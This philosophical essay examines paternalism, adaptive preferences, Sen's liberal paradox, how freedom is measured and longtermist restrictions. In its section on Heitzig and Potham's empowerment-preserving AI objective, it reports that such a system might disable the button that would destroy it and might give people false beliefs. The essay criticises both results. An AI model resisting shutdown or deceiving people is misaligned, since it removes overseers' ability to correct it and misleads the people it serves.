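William Edmundson defends Feinberg in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005). He argues that Arneson's case for criminalising some kinds of self-harm depends on an "ideal-regarding" concept of interests, on which something can be in a person's interest even if she doesn't want it. Edmundson treats this as a drawback but allows that it may be worth accepting, and objective-list theorists already accept it. Arneson's point about degrees still seems right, but it is consistent with a right strong enough to outweigh everything except serious harm.

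### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) would go much further than a seat-belt law by banning cigarettes and trans fats, making restaurants serve smaller portions, and controlling how much people save and borrow. She starts from a case that soft paternalists accept, in which a man next to you is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. He doesn't believe your warning, so you would grab his arm.

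Conly thinks that many everyday situations are essentially the same, because people make mistakes that information doesn't correct. A smoker may know the statistics and still fail to appreciate what they mean for him. Conly finds no neutral way to decide whether he is informed, and no sharp line between voluntary and involuntary choices. She therefore replaces Feinberg's test with a comparison of the benefits and drawbacks of coercion, including the psychological burden of being coerced.

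A review in *Contemporary Political Theory*, also titled *Against autonomy* (2014), describes her view as "means-only" paternalism, in which the government helps people reach goals they have set for themselves. She does not claim to know what people should want. She says, for example, that smokers typically wish they had never started.

Mill held that taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get differs only in degree from prohibiting it, so anyone who rejects prohibition should also reject the tax. Conly agrees that the difference is only one of degree but draws the opposite conclusion, that people who accept very high cigarette taxes have no good reason to reject a ban. She adds that milder measures had not done enough, because about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked. By 2022 the figure had fallen below 12 per cent without a ban, which weakens that part of her case.

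Dworkin objects that a ban requires punishment. We can tell a reckless driver that he deserves a penalty because he endangered others, but a motorcyclist without a helmet endangered mainly himself. Conly would often prosecute cigarette makers instead of smokers. Dworkin considers that an improvement, but it still means jailing people for selling customers something they want. He is more comfortable with taxes, permits and cars that won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt.

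Conly's cost-benefit test can also justify coercing some people for the benefit of others. Imagine 1,000 smokers, of whom 700 wish they could stop and 300 would smoke even if they reasoned perfectly. If a ban benefits each of the 700 by 2 points and harms each of the 300 by 3, the net gain is 1,400 − 900 = 500 points. But the ban is not a means to any goal of the 300, so the state is coercing them for other people's good. Mill objected similarly to limiting the number of beer houses, which inconveniences everyone because some people would drink too much.

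Bans may also stop people from learning to choose. Feinberg argues in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that people can hardly develop critical judgment if the law forces them to refrain from immoral conduct. The same may be true of imprudent conduct, though a person who dies from a mistake can't learn from it.

### When more options mean less autonomy

Removing an option can leave a person more in charge of her life. Whether a measure of freedom shows this as a loss or a gain depends on the period it covers. We could count the options she has now, or add up how autonomous she will be over the rest of her life.

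The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted a willing addict with an unwilling one. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) explains that both want the drug, but the unwilling addict doesn't identify with his desire and experiences it as an alien force. If the drug disappeared, he would have one fewer option but more control over his life. The willing addict would resent losing the drug, but his lifetime autonomy might also increase if he would otherwise have lost his job and health because of it. A soft paternalist can readily help the unwilling addict, but before interfering with the willing one, she would have to show that his choice isn't voluntary enough.

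Manipulation can undermine a choice without changing the options. A soft paternalist may step in when someone has been deceived or brainwashed, but gradual influence is harder to judge. Knutzen discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who serves her husband in everything, forms no interests of her own and is proud of it. Some philosophers call her autonomous because nobody forces her to defer to him, while others think autonomy requires independence of mind. Even if she lacks autonomy, it doesn't follow that the state should intervene.

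Regulating the manipulator is often better than overruling the person being manipulated. Mill thought drink sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was "a real evil" that justified restrictions on them. He also saw considerable force in the case for closing public gambling houses while leaving people free to gamble at home, but he did not commit himself to it.

Binding oneself in advance creates a conflict between earlier and later choices. When Odysseus begged his crew to untie him from the mast, they overrode his choice by refusing, but they were following his own earlier orders. Feinberg's idea of sovereignty allows for this, because it lets people commit their future selves.

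Keeping Odysseus tied to the mast is easy to justify because the Sirens' song destroys his judgment. Suppose a gambler asks a casino to turn her away for ten years. After six she is calm and solvent, and wants to spend one evening there with friends. If the casino refuses, it enforces a decision by her younger self, who knew less about her life than she does now. An agreement she could cancel with a month's notice would be better, since it would keep her from acting on impulse but still let her act on a considered change of mind.

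Selling oneself into slavery is the extreme case. Suppose a woman has 20 options today and 40 years to live, and her autonomy is normally worth 5 points a year, or 200 points over the rest of her life. If courts enforced slavery contracts, she would have a 21st option, so anyone who measures autonomy by counting present options would have to welcome the change. But if she took that option, her total would drop to about zero.

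Mill thought the law was right not to enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. A person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose at least endurable, but a slave can't leave, so his staying is no evidence that he still accepts his position. Mill also argued that we let people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty, and that this reason can't require us to let a person be "free not to be free".

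Feinberg has more trouble here because, on Arneson's reading, Feinberg's notion of sovereignty lets people give up almost all of their future freedom. A follower of Feinberg could demand overwhelming proof that the choice was voluntary, or point out that a court can decline to enforce a contract without punishing anyone. Neither reply explains what would be wrong with enforcing a fully voluntary contract.

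Adding up lifetime autonomy does explain it, but it also counts against choices we ordinarily admire. Suppose the same woman wants to climb a mountain and has a 2 per cent chance of dying on it. Her expected loss is 0.02 × 200 = 4 points. A consequentialist about autonomy, who wants as much of it as possible, has a reason to stop her unless the climb adds at least that much to her autonomy. Dworkin objects that we can also honour a value, which here would mean letting her climb. His objection is in line with Schmidt's distinction between promoting and respecting freedom.

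| Case | If we count present options | If we add up lifetime autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Leave the drug available | Take it away |
| Willing addict | Leave the drug available | Take it away if addiction will cost him more control than losing the drug would |
| Odysseus | Leave him untied | Tie him up and ignore his pleas |
| Slavery contract | Let people sign | Refuse to enforce it |
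| Climber | Let her go | Stop her unless climbing adds more autonomy than the risk takes away |

Feinberg's check on voluntariness handles the addicts, Odysseus and the climber better than either measure does, because it depends on how people came to their choices. But it is a rule for when to interfere and does not rank futures.

### Wanting less because less is available

A choice can pass the usual checks and still reflect a lifetime of deprivation. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people want less because less is available to them. *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (Cholbi, 2018) reserves the term for preferences formed under unjust conditions.

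Jon Elster introduced the idea of adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Cholbi points out that it isn't wrong to give up on the unattainable. If your favourite coffee shop closes, you should stop wanting to go there. The fox's mistake is to decide, without evidence, that the grapes were not worth having. Cholbi thinks that real people with adaptive preferences have seldom tried for something and failed. Usually they have grown up regarding it as unthinkable for people like them.

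The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women who stay in abusive marriages because they believe abuse is part of a woman's lot, and people who tolerate a lack of clean water. Amartya Sen describes people who reject a diagnosis and so go without the treatment they need.

If we defer to the choices of people who have come to accept deprivation, we will leave them deprived. Estimating how much they suffer is better, as long as we don't rely on asking whether they are satisfied. A doctor can find out that a woman is in pain even if she thinks such pain is normal. But some people really do stop minding what they lack, and then even a perfect estimate of felt suffering would show nothing wrong. A hedonist would accept that result, but anyone who thinks a contented woman is still worse off for being barred from university has to consider something other than her feelings.

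Looking at people's options copes better with adaptive preferences than estimating felt suffering does. A woman barred from university lacks that option whether or not she wants it. We can open the university to her without deciding what she really wants or overriding anything she says. If she still doesn't apply, she may have good reasons or may still find the idea unthinkable, and we can't tell which from her list of options. We also can't tell from the list what to fix first. Clean water is more urgent than a university place mainly because dirty water makes people ill.

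Treating adaptive preferences as a reason to overrule people is riskier. Cholbi argues that the widespread desire to work is adaptive, and that policymakers should give it less weight if jobs become scarce. He may be right, but an official who can discount such a common desire could discount almost any other.

### A harm that everyone can foresee

The hardest case for the autonomy proposal is one where nobody has misled the chooser, deprivation hasn't shaped her wants, and the outcome is certain. Dworkin's examples of people who knowingly put something else before their health include athletes who take dangerous drugs to perform better. Suppose a sprinter can take a drug that will make her a champion for two years and leave her in severe joint pain from age 40 to 70. It has this effect on everyone who takes it. She has met retired athletes in that state and thought about the choice for a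 year, and she wants the drug.

WillPearson suggested promoting freedom partly because nobody can measure everyone's flourishing. That reason doesn't apply to the sprinter's pain, which is about as predictable as any future feeling can be, so nobody needs freedom as a proxy for it.

Mill's argument from knowledge still has some force. The sprinter knows better than her doctors how much winning matters to her, so even if they predict her pain perfectly, they could be wrong that the bargain is bad for her. If it does serve her own goals, Conly's argument for correcting people's choice of means gives no reason to stop her. But the worse the pain, the harder it is to believe that a medal makes up for it, and someone who gives priority to preventing agony will reject the bargain altogether.

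Measuring her autonomy doesn't help. If we count her present options, we should let her have the drug, and if we add up her autonomy over her lifetime, we may even have to recommend it. Suppose her prize money raises her autonomy from 5 points a year to 7 for 50 years, and the pain lowers it by 1 point a year for 30. Her total goes up by 100 − 30 = 70. A planner who wanted to maximise lifetime autonomy would count the thirty years of pain only for the options it took away, and would have a reason to press the drug on her even if she refused it.

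A defender of autonomy can say that we should respect the sprinter's choice anyway. Mogensen describes a morality of respect that recognises people's authority to direct their own lives "even if they do so imprudently". On that view, it could be wrong to stop her from taking the drug, even though taking it will make the outcome worse. This is a reasonable position, but a duty of respect doesn't rank outcomes.

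That matters when a longtermist compares futures. In one, a million athletes take the drug, which adds up to 30 million years of severe pain. In another, nobody ever invents it. Respecting the athletes' right to run their own lives doesn't require anyone to invent the drug, so she can fully respect that right and still prefer the future without the drug. If she ranked the futures by the options athletes have, she would prefer the one with it.

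## Whose autonomy counts when individuals and groups conflict?

The sprinter will bear the pain of her choice herself. A hobbyist who can build a deadly virus in his garage puts everyone else at risk, so most people would want their government to stop him. A ban would take away one of his options and give the rest of the country more control over what happens to them. Someone who ranks futures by autonomy has to decide whether the ban makes the country more or less autonomous overall.

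### The members and the group

Someone judging a group's freedom could add up how free each member is, or look at the group's collective autonomy, which is its ability to decide its own affairs and carry out those decisions.

Both approaches will usually favour the ban. Suppose 50 hobbyists in a country of a million people can make such viruses. There is one chance in a thousand that one of them will start an epidemic, which would take 20 options from every inhabitant. The ban removes 50 options and saves an expected 0.001 × 20 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 options. It also increases collective autonomy, because the country can now enforce a decision not to have an epidemic, which any of the 50 could previously have overruled.

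If a neighbouring empire imposed the same ban, the inhabitants would gain and lose the same options, but their country wouldn't have decided anything. The two approaches can also conflict outright. If the country votes by 600,000 to 400,000 to close the minority's temples, it exercises its collective autonomy but makes many of its members less free.

Adding up members' options can also overstate what people can do together. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people locked in a room with one key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door will let only one person out before it locks for good. Each is free to leave as long as nobody else does, so counting each person's options gives ten freedoms to leave, although only one person can get out. The same problem would arise in a crowded future where anyone could live by the sea but there was room for only one person in a thousand.

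### Two readers and one book

A majority that closes temples is an obvious threat to individuals. But individual and collective choice can conflict even when everybody in the group agrees. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking a society's possible outcomes can meet three modest conditions:

- The rule works whatever people happen to prefer.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
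- At least two people each have the final say over at least one private matter, such as whether to sleep on their back or their side.

His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude thinks the book is indecent and would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than have Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to. So their preferences, from best to worst, are:

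| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Whether Prude reads a book is his own business, so "nobody reads" must rank above "Prude reads". Whether Lewd reads one is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads" must rank above "nobody reads". And both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so that must rank higher too. Putting these together gives

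Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads,

which goes round in a circle. Whichever outcome the society picks, another one ranks above it. If it lets each man decide about his own reading, Lewd gets the book, and both of them would rather Prude had read it.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found a similar case with two neighbours who hate each other. Alice loves blue and hates red, while Bob loves green and hates yellow. Each would put up with the colour they hate if the other had to do the same. Left to themselves, they paint their houses blue and green, but both would prefer red and yellow.

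### Ways out of the paradox

The circle appears only because each man cares about what the other reads. Julian Blau proved that the paradox can't arise without "nosy" preferences of this kind. Sen hoped that people would come to respect each other's personal choices, which would make the conflict rare. But nobody can guarantee that they will, and it is even harder for a longtermist to predict how nosy people will be in a thousand years.

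Some preferences about other people's private lives may be harmless if we can compare how strongly people feel. If Alice's wish to see Bob suffer in a yellow house is weaker than Bob's wish for a green one, a rule that adds up the strength of everyone's wishes lets Bob choose. But his freedom then depends on his neighbours not hating him too much, which seems a poor basis for a private right.

Gibbard suggested letting people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised to leave it alone, and both would prefer that to Lewd reading it. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather throw it away. To enforce the contract, someone would have to watch Prude to make sure he read it.

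Prude and Lewd could also decide in turn. If Prude decides first, he knows that Lewd will read the book unless he reads it himself, so he reads it willingly and nobody has to enforce anything. This works because there is only one copy of the book. It doesn't help Alice and Bob, since Bob prefers a green house whatever colour Alice has chosen.

Another proposal applies unanimity only to the choice of a code of rights. If everyone agrees to a code that lets people choose their own books, nobody may reopen it later because two people dislike one result. Some of Sen's critics went further and redefined liberalism so that people are free to act only when nobody objects. Sen replied that this principle avoids the conflict because it requires nothing beyond the Pareto principle.

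Sen concluded that unanimity can't be a universal rule, and he seems right. Each man prefers "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads" partly because of what he wants for the other's life, so their agreement is a weak reason to overrule either of them.

Changing the definition of freedom does not remove the conflict. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that the republican view, which counts people as unfree if someone could arbitrarily stop them, is formally very similar to Sen's condition about private matters and leads to a version of the same paradox. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can also arise in a theory of rights that allows for people who understand the same events differently. Others had hoped that such a theory might avoid it.

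### Chappell's consequentialism about autonomy

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell builds the restriction on nosy preferences into what he counts as valuable. On the view he describes, each person is the final authority on what would be good within their own life, apart from its effects on others. They may choose imprudently, and other people's wishes about how they should live have no weight.

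Chappell's example is a young man who wants to leave a traditional religious community. Everyone else in it wants him to stay, many of them out of love. Chappell holds that their wishes don't count, however many of them there are. But if a magical curse would kill the others painfully when anyone left, their wish to stay alive would count, because it is about their own lives. The young man might then have to give up his plans so that the others could live.

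This view breaks the circle in the case of Prude and Lewd. If we discard what each man wants for the other, only Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it remain, so Lewd should have it.

It is often harder to tell which wishes are about a person's own life. The young man's mother may want him to stay for his sake, but she may also want to see her son every day, which is a wish about her own life. Chappell leaves readers with the similar question of whether his view implies that open relationships are better than exclusive ones. A woman who wants her husband to be faithful has a wish about both her own marriage and his conduct.

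Discarding people's wishes about how others should live leaves little basis for valuing collective self-government, because almost any wish about how a group should live is partly a wish of that kind. The 70 townspeople who would rather run their town than hand it to an AI can't do so without governing the other 30. Their wishes about their own lives, such as the wish to have a vote, can still count, but those alone don't give them authority over the rest.

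### One life against five

Chappell thinks philosophers wrongly assume that anyone who values autonomy must reject consequentialism, the view that we should bring about the best outcomes. He considers a standard case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Critics say that respect for autonomy requires leaving the man alone, since it is his body. Chappell replies that the five also want a say in what happens to their bodies. On his view, pushing the man maximises autonomy because five people, rather than one, get the future they want for themselves.

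He doesn't want a society where people push strangers off bridges. He thinks there is a strong practical case for giving everyone a right that others not kill them or use their bodies without permission, and a much weaker case for a right to have everyone else protect one's body. But he bases this on the good results of such rights. In his view, the idea of autonomy itself doesn't explain why causing a death is worse than allowing one.

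A deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes, can reply that we should respect autonomy instead of maximising it. She can also point to Raz's condition of independence. The runaway trolley kills the five without coercing or manipulating them, but whoever pushes the man makes him serve somebody else's purpose without asking him. If autonomy includes not being under another person's control, pushing the man violates his autonomy in a way that the trolley doesn't violate theirs.

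This reply explains what is special about the push, but it doesn't show that we shouldn't maximise autonomy. If five attackers were each about to push someone off a bridge, and the only way to stop them all was to push a sixth person, someone who wanted to minimise the number of people under another's control would push. To forbid this, the deontologist has to say that each of us must avoid wronging people ourselves, even when this means that others commit more wrongs. Many people hold that view, but it goes beyond the claim that autonomy is valuable.

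Schmidt describes two ways to include respect in a theory of freedom. Some philosophers add a second notion of freedom that has moral rules built in. Others keep one notion and give extra weight to equal or sufficient freedom when they rank outcomes. Schmidt takes the second approach, but a minimum level of freedom for everyone would not rule out pushing the man off the bridge, since pushing him leaves one person below the minimum instead of five. He therefore also assumes a separate reason not to act in ways that foreseeably involve severe violations of people's freedom.

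The two sides may rank futures similarly. A deontologist can agree that it is better if five people survive than if only one does, and still refuse to push one person to their death to save the five. The two sides disagree about what a longtermist may do to bring about the better future.

### Can total freedom change?

Chappell's advice to maximise autonomy assumes that one outcome can contain more of it than another. But Steiner thinks the total amount of freedom is fixed and only its distribution can change.

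A simple case shows why someone might think the total amount of freedom is fixed. Ann and Ben live on an island with ten fields. Ann controls seven, Ben controls three, and each keeps the other out. On Steiner's measure, the share of acts that nobody prevents, Ann scores 0.7 and Ben scores 0.3. If Ann hands over two fields, each scores 0.5. The total is 1 either way, because whatever one person gains the other loses. If this were true in general, a longtermist could not prefer a future because it had more freedom, only because it distributed freedom better. Steiner thinks everyone should have an equal share.

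Carter argues that the total can vary. Suppose Ann and Ben, on the same island, quarrel over two of Ann's fields, and each threatens to shoot the other on sight there. Neither can use those fields, so Ann scores 0.5 and Ben 0.3, for a total of 0.8. A truce that gave the fields back to Ann would raise the total without lowering Ben's score. The total is fixed only if someone can always use whatever others are kept out of.

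Schmidt finds Carter's case convincing and thinks it is even clearer when the size of the population can change. The Ability View makes it clearer still, because some people can gain abilities without others having to lose any. For example, a vaccine lets people who would otherwise have been sick in bed travel and work.

### Adding up unequal freedom

If total freedom can vary, someone has to decide how to add it up. For example, one future might have five people with a freedom score of 25 and five with 0, while another has ten people with 9 each. A simple sum ranks the unequal future higher, at 125 to 90.

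Giving more weight to people with less freedom reverses the ranking. If we add up the square roots of people's freedom scores, the unequal future scores 5 × 5 + 5 × 0 = 25, and the equal one scores 10 × 3 = 30. So two longtermists could agree on every measurement of freedom and still disagree about which future to aim for, because they combine the measurements differently.

Schmidt uses a weighted sum of people's freedom, and adding up square roots is one version of it. He prefers a weighted sum to a simple one because extra freedom probably does more good for people who have little. He also prefers it to aiming for the greatest equal freedom, since some inequality seems acceptable if it makes people much freer overall. For example, a strict egalitarian would rank a group of ten people with freedom scores of 8 above a group with five people at 9 and five at 16, although everyone in the second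 group has more freedom. Adding square roots ranks the second group higher, with a total of 35 compared with about 28 for the first.

But in a weighted sum, gains at the top can still outweigh misery at the bottom. If the five lucky people in the unequal future rise from 25 to anything above 36, that future scores higher than the equal one, even though the other five still have no freedom. Schmidt's guarantee of sufficient freedom for everyone can block this, but someone must then decide how much is sufficient.

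### A rule that protects the last choice

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a rule that protects the people with the least power far more strongly. They want to design AI systems that preserve and increase human power, so they need a measure of that power for the systems to increase. Their system considers a wide range of goals that people might have and estimates how well each person could attain them, without trying to learn what people actually want.

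A person's capability C for a goal is roughly the probability that she will attain it, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum is over all her possible goals and ζ is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to reliability. Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural choice. Ignoring delay, a woman who can pick any of eight goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, each goal adds ¼ instead of 1, and she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Unlike the older measure of empowerment, this one also allows for people's mistakes.

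To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham begin with axioms and work out which formulas satisfy them. In plain words, the main ones are:

- Only individuals' power counts, and it doesn't matter who has it.
- If one person gains power and nobody loses any, the total rises.
- People who have the same power in both situations make no difference to how the two compare.
- Adding someone with unlimited power changes nothing.
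- Delaying everyone's goals equally doesn't change the ranking.
- Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the weaker one doesn't end up ahead.
- Some losses to one person are so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.

They prove that these axioms, together with one about how a single person's power adds up across unrelated parts of her life, lead to the formula

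P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum is over people and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule opposes inequality. The proof needs only one of the last two axioms in the list.

In the simpler case where ξ is 1, someone who can reliably attain n goals adds 1/n to the sum, and the total P goes up as the sum goes down. A person with one attainable goal adds 1, a person with two adds ½, and a person with a million adds almost nothing. Taking away one of a man's last two goals raises the sum by ½. Giving any number of new goals to another person who has two lowers it by less than ½, so her gain cannot make up for his loss.

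Heitzig and Potham generalise this result by showing that if one person drops from 1 bit of power to 0, no increase in the power of k others who also have 1 bit can compensate, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This protects one person against the gains of three others when ξ is 2, and of 1,023 others when ξ is 10. They admit that such strong protection may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. It still isn't a right in the deontologist's sense, because the gains of enough other people can always outweigh one person's loss. To protect one person against the gains of everyone now alive, ξ would have to be about 33.

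The rule treats the earlier example differently from square roots. If the five unlucky people have one attainable goal each, their power is as low as it normally gets for someone sure of attaining a goal. With ξ at 1, they contribute 5 to the sum, while ten people with nine goals each contribute only 10/9, or about 1.1. A smaller sum is better, so the equal future ranks higher however many goals the lucky five have.

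Each extra person lowers P, because everyone with limited power adds something to the sum. This gives strange results when comparing populations of different sizes. A population of ten people, each with 1,024 attainable goals, scores about 6.7 bits, while a population of twenty such people scores about 5.7. Schmidt's weighted sum would rank the larger population higher. The formula makes more sense for dividing power among people who already exist, and Heitzig and Potham expect problems from population ethics in very large settings.

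They also worked out how an AI system that followed the rule would behave in some very simple situations. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people given as many as possible would make too many mistakes. For one model of human error with ζ at 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably a person picks what suits her goal. If β is 3, that is about 19. The system would also ask people to confirm irreversible orders, and it would generally divide resources equally.

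Some of the results are less welcome. In most versions of one example, the system lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. Heitzig and Potham also say that it might give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to attain, which would violate Raz's condition of independence.

Heitzig and Potham's first axiom leaves out collective autonomy, as the disabled button shows. If a whole country votes to scrap the system but can't, it has lost an important part of its collective autonomy, even if the system helps every citizen attain more goals than before. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which groups also have power, based on the goals their members could attain together. This would count the loss, though someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each of the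 many overlapping groups in any society.

All of this is theory so far. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop ways of estimating the measures in large settings, and they call for independent critics to look for faults in the whole approach.

### How much freedom can a small risk outweigh?

WillPearson and his critic disagreed about whether a benevolent AI should check people's supercomputers for dangerous rival AIs, and they also discussed how much risk is acceptable. WillPearson pointed out that the phone in his pocket would once have counted as a dangerous supercomputer, and that most of the world now has one. The critic replied that people can have phones because nobody can use one to take over the world. He was even willing to let someone take a supercomputer to a place that was hard to monitor and do research there, as long as they didn't use it to build a dangerous AI. However, this condition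 would protect other people only if the traveller followed it.

WillPearson then asked about a one-in-a-billion chance that he would build one. He worried that if we judge only by whether people survive, the enormous number of possible future lives will justify stopping him. But a society that stops people like him will be less free throughout its history, and he wanted that loss to count too.

It should count, but it doesn't settle the matter in his favour, because a catastrophe would destroy people's freedom too. He also compares the risk from one person with the burden of a policy on everybody. If eight billion people each have an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is about 99.97 per cent.

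Suppose that monitoring always works and that a catastrophe would leave nobody with any freedom. Someone who maximises total freedom should then monitor people whenever the chance of catastrophe without monitoring is greater than the share of everyone's freedom that monitoring takes away. If monitoring takes away 5 per cent, and there are eight billion people, it is worth having if each of them has more than about one chance in 156 billion of causing the catastrophe, a probability too small for anyone to estimate with confidence.

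In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that we may really face such a choice. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been useful and some have been harmful, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be 8,000 people today.

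If any citizen can destroy a city, individual freedom and collective autonomy both require some control. The victims of an attack lose every option they had, and the country has little power to carry out its own decisions. Chappell's view also supports some control, because people's wish not to be killed is about their own lives.

Bostrom thinks a civilisation could survive some "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, only with extremely effective policing and global government. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend this outright, and he recognises that a tyrant could use such a system.

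To include that danger, let q be the chance that monitoring leads to a tyranny that leaves people with no freedom. Expected freedom is (1 − q)(1 − s) of the full amount with monitoring and 1 − p without it. If constant surveillance takes away a fifth of people's freedom and has a one-in-ten chance of ending in tyranny, expected freedom with monitoring is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the full amount. Monitoring is then worth having only if the risk of catastrophe without it is above 28 per cent. A small risk of catastrophe therefore can't justify surveillance that severe, at least if we count only the people alive when it begins.

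It could more easily justify a narrower rule. A government that controls the few materials needed for a deadly virus restricts most people very little, and it doesn't need to put a camera in anyone's home. Citizens can also repeal a law about laboratory supplies at the next election, but they might find it much harder to abolish a surveillance system if the government can use it to listen to every conversation about abolishing it.

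## May present people be restricted to protect the freedom of future people?

Voters can repeal a law that restricts them, but people born next century can't vote on what we do now. If our choices would leave them with few options, someone who values freedom has a reason to limit what we may do. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a version of this argument.

### The German climate decision

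Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. Parliament set yearly limits up to 2030 and left the government to set later ones in 2025. The people who complained to the court, some of them minors, thought the limits allowed far too much in emissions.

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the judges rejected most of the complaints. They did not find that parliament had breached its duty to protect life, health and property, or its separate constitutional duty to act on climate change. But they upheld a claim about freedom, with roughly this reasoning:

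1. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, and nobody knows how to remove it from the air on a large scale.
2. The constitution obliges the state to stop the warming, and parliament has set the limit at well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C.
3. Germany can therefore emit only a limited amount more, even if nobody knows exactly how much.
4. Nearly everything people do causes some emissions, so if the country uses up its budget early, the state will have to restrict nearly every kind of freedom later.
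5. A law that permits emissions today therefore already affects later freedom, and parliament has to justify that effect while it can still change course.

An official advisory council had estimated the remaining carbon budget at 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020, for a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.75°C. The emissions that parliament allowed would nearly exhaust this budget by 2030, leaving barely enough for another year.

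The judges also stressed how much time people would have to adapt. A ban on polluting cars restricts people far less once everyone can get a clean car. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and can emit only 1,000 more. If it starts now and cuts by the same amount each year, it has 20 years to reach zero. If it first keeps emitting 100 units a year for eight years, it has 200 units left and must reach zero in four years.

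From this the judges concluded that one generation may not use up much of the budget while making little of the effort to cut emissions, if that leaves later generations with a drastic burden. The court ordered a modest remedy, leaving the emission limits in force and giving parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how the cuts would continue after 2030. Schmidt cites the case in support of his view, but he overstates the ruling when he writes that the court overturned a proposed bill.

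The complainants in this case were defending their own freedom after 2030. The Federal Constitutional Court held that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights, and that the state has a duty to protect future generations but no individual can enforce it. The judges also dismissed the freedom claim of complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal, because German restrictions would never apply to them. Krämer-Hoppe (2021), in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, calls the "intertemporal guarantee of freedom" a new dimension of human rights. So far, this guarantee protects living people against losing their own freedom later, and extending it to people in the year 3000 requires a further argument.

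### Scale, level and swamping

According to Schmidt's Scale Argument, the reasons for valuing freedom apply to people whenever they live, and there may be a great many later people. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite an estimate of 10¹⁴ future people if humanity stays on Earth, about 10,000 for every person now alive. If we can predictably make so many people freer, the effect on total freedom will probably be huge. We might do this by preventing extinction or by making a lasting tyranny less likely.

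Schmidt's Level Argument adds that each of those future people might be much freer than we are. People's abilities have grown enormously since industrialisation, and automation and medicine could extend them further. Many societies have also only recently relaxed their norms about gender and family. Schmidt treats this argument as secondary, and the extra weight he gives to people with little freedom weakens it. If each person's freedom counts as the square root of their score, raising a poor person's score from 4 to 9 adds as much as raising a very free person's from 100 to 121. He accepts that helping the global poor may therefore come first.

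The Scale Argument may justify restrictions that are too severe to accept. Suppose 10¹⁴ people will live if humanity survives, each as free on average as the eight billion alive today. Taking away 1 per cent of everyone's freedom now would be as great a loss as taking away all the freedom of 80 million people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save, in expectation, the freedom of 100 million people. Someone who maximises total freedom should therefore accept the restriction if it reduced the risk by that much. She should even take away all of everyone's freedom now if that reduced the risk by more than one in 12,500.

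Schmidt calls this the Swamping Objection. Liberals would end up endorsing interference with living people for the sake of "a long and glorious future".

A shorter future makes the problem less extreme. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent every century, humanity can expect to last only about ten more centuries, which means 100 billion more people at 100 million births a year. Taking away everyone's freedom would then have to reduce the risk by 8 percentage points to be worth it, but a 1 per cent restriction would still need to reduce it by only 0.08 percentage points. Schmidt and Barrett point out that anyone who counts on a much longer future probably has to assume that the risk will become very low after the next century or so.

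Schmidt thinks climate policy justifies some restrictions, so he doesn't want to rule them all out. He adds that longtermists can accept limits on what they may do to living people. His own duty to avoid severe violations of freedom would presumably forbid enslaving everybody, but a 1 per cent loss of freedom isn't severe. His main defence is that we will seldom have to choose between our freedom and that of later people.

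### Does freedom now lead to freedom later?

He claims that aiming at a good long-term distribution of freedom typically gives us strong reasons to protect freedom now, which he calls General Convergence. The best policy for later people may not be the best one for us, but he thinks it will usually be fairly good for us because freedom tends to lead to more freedom.

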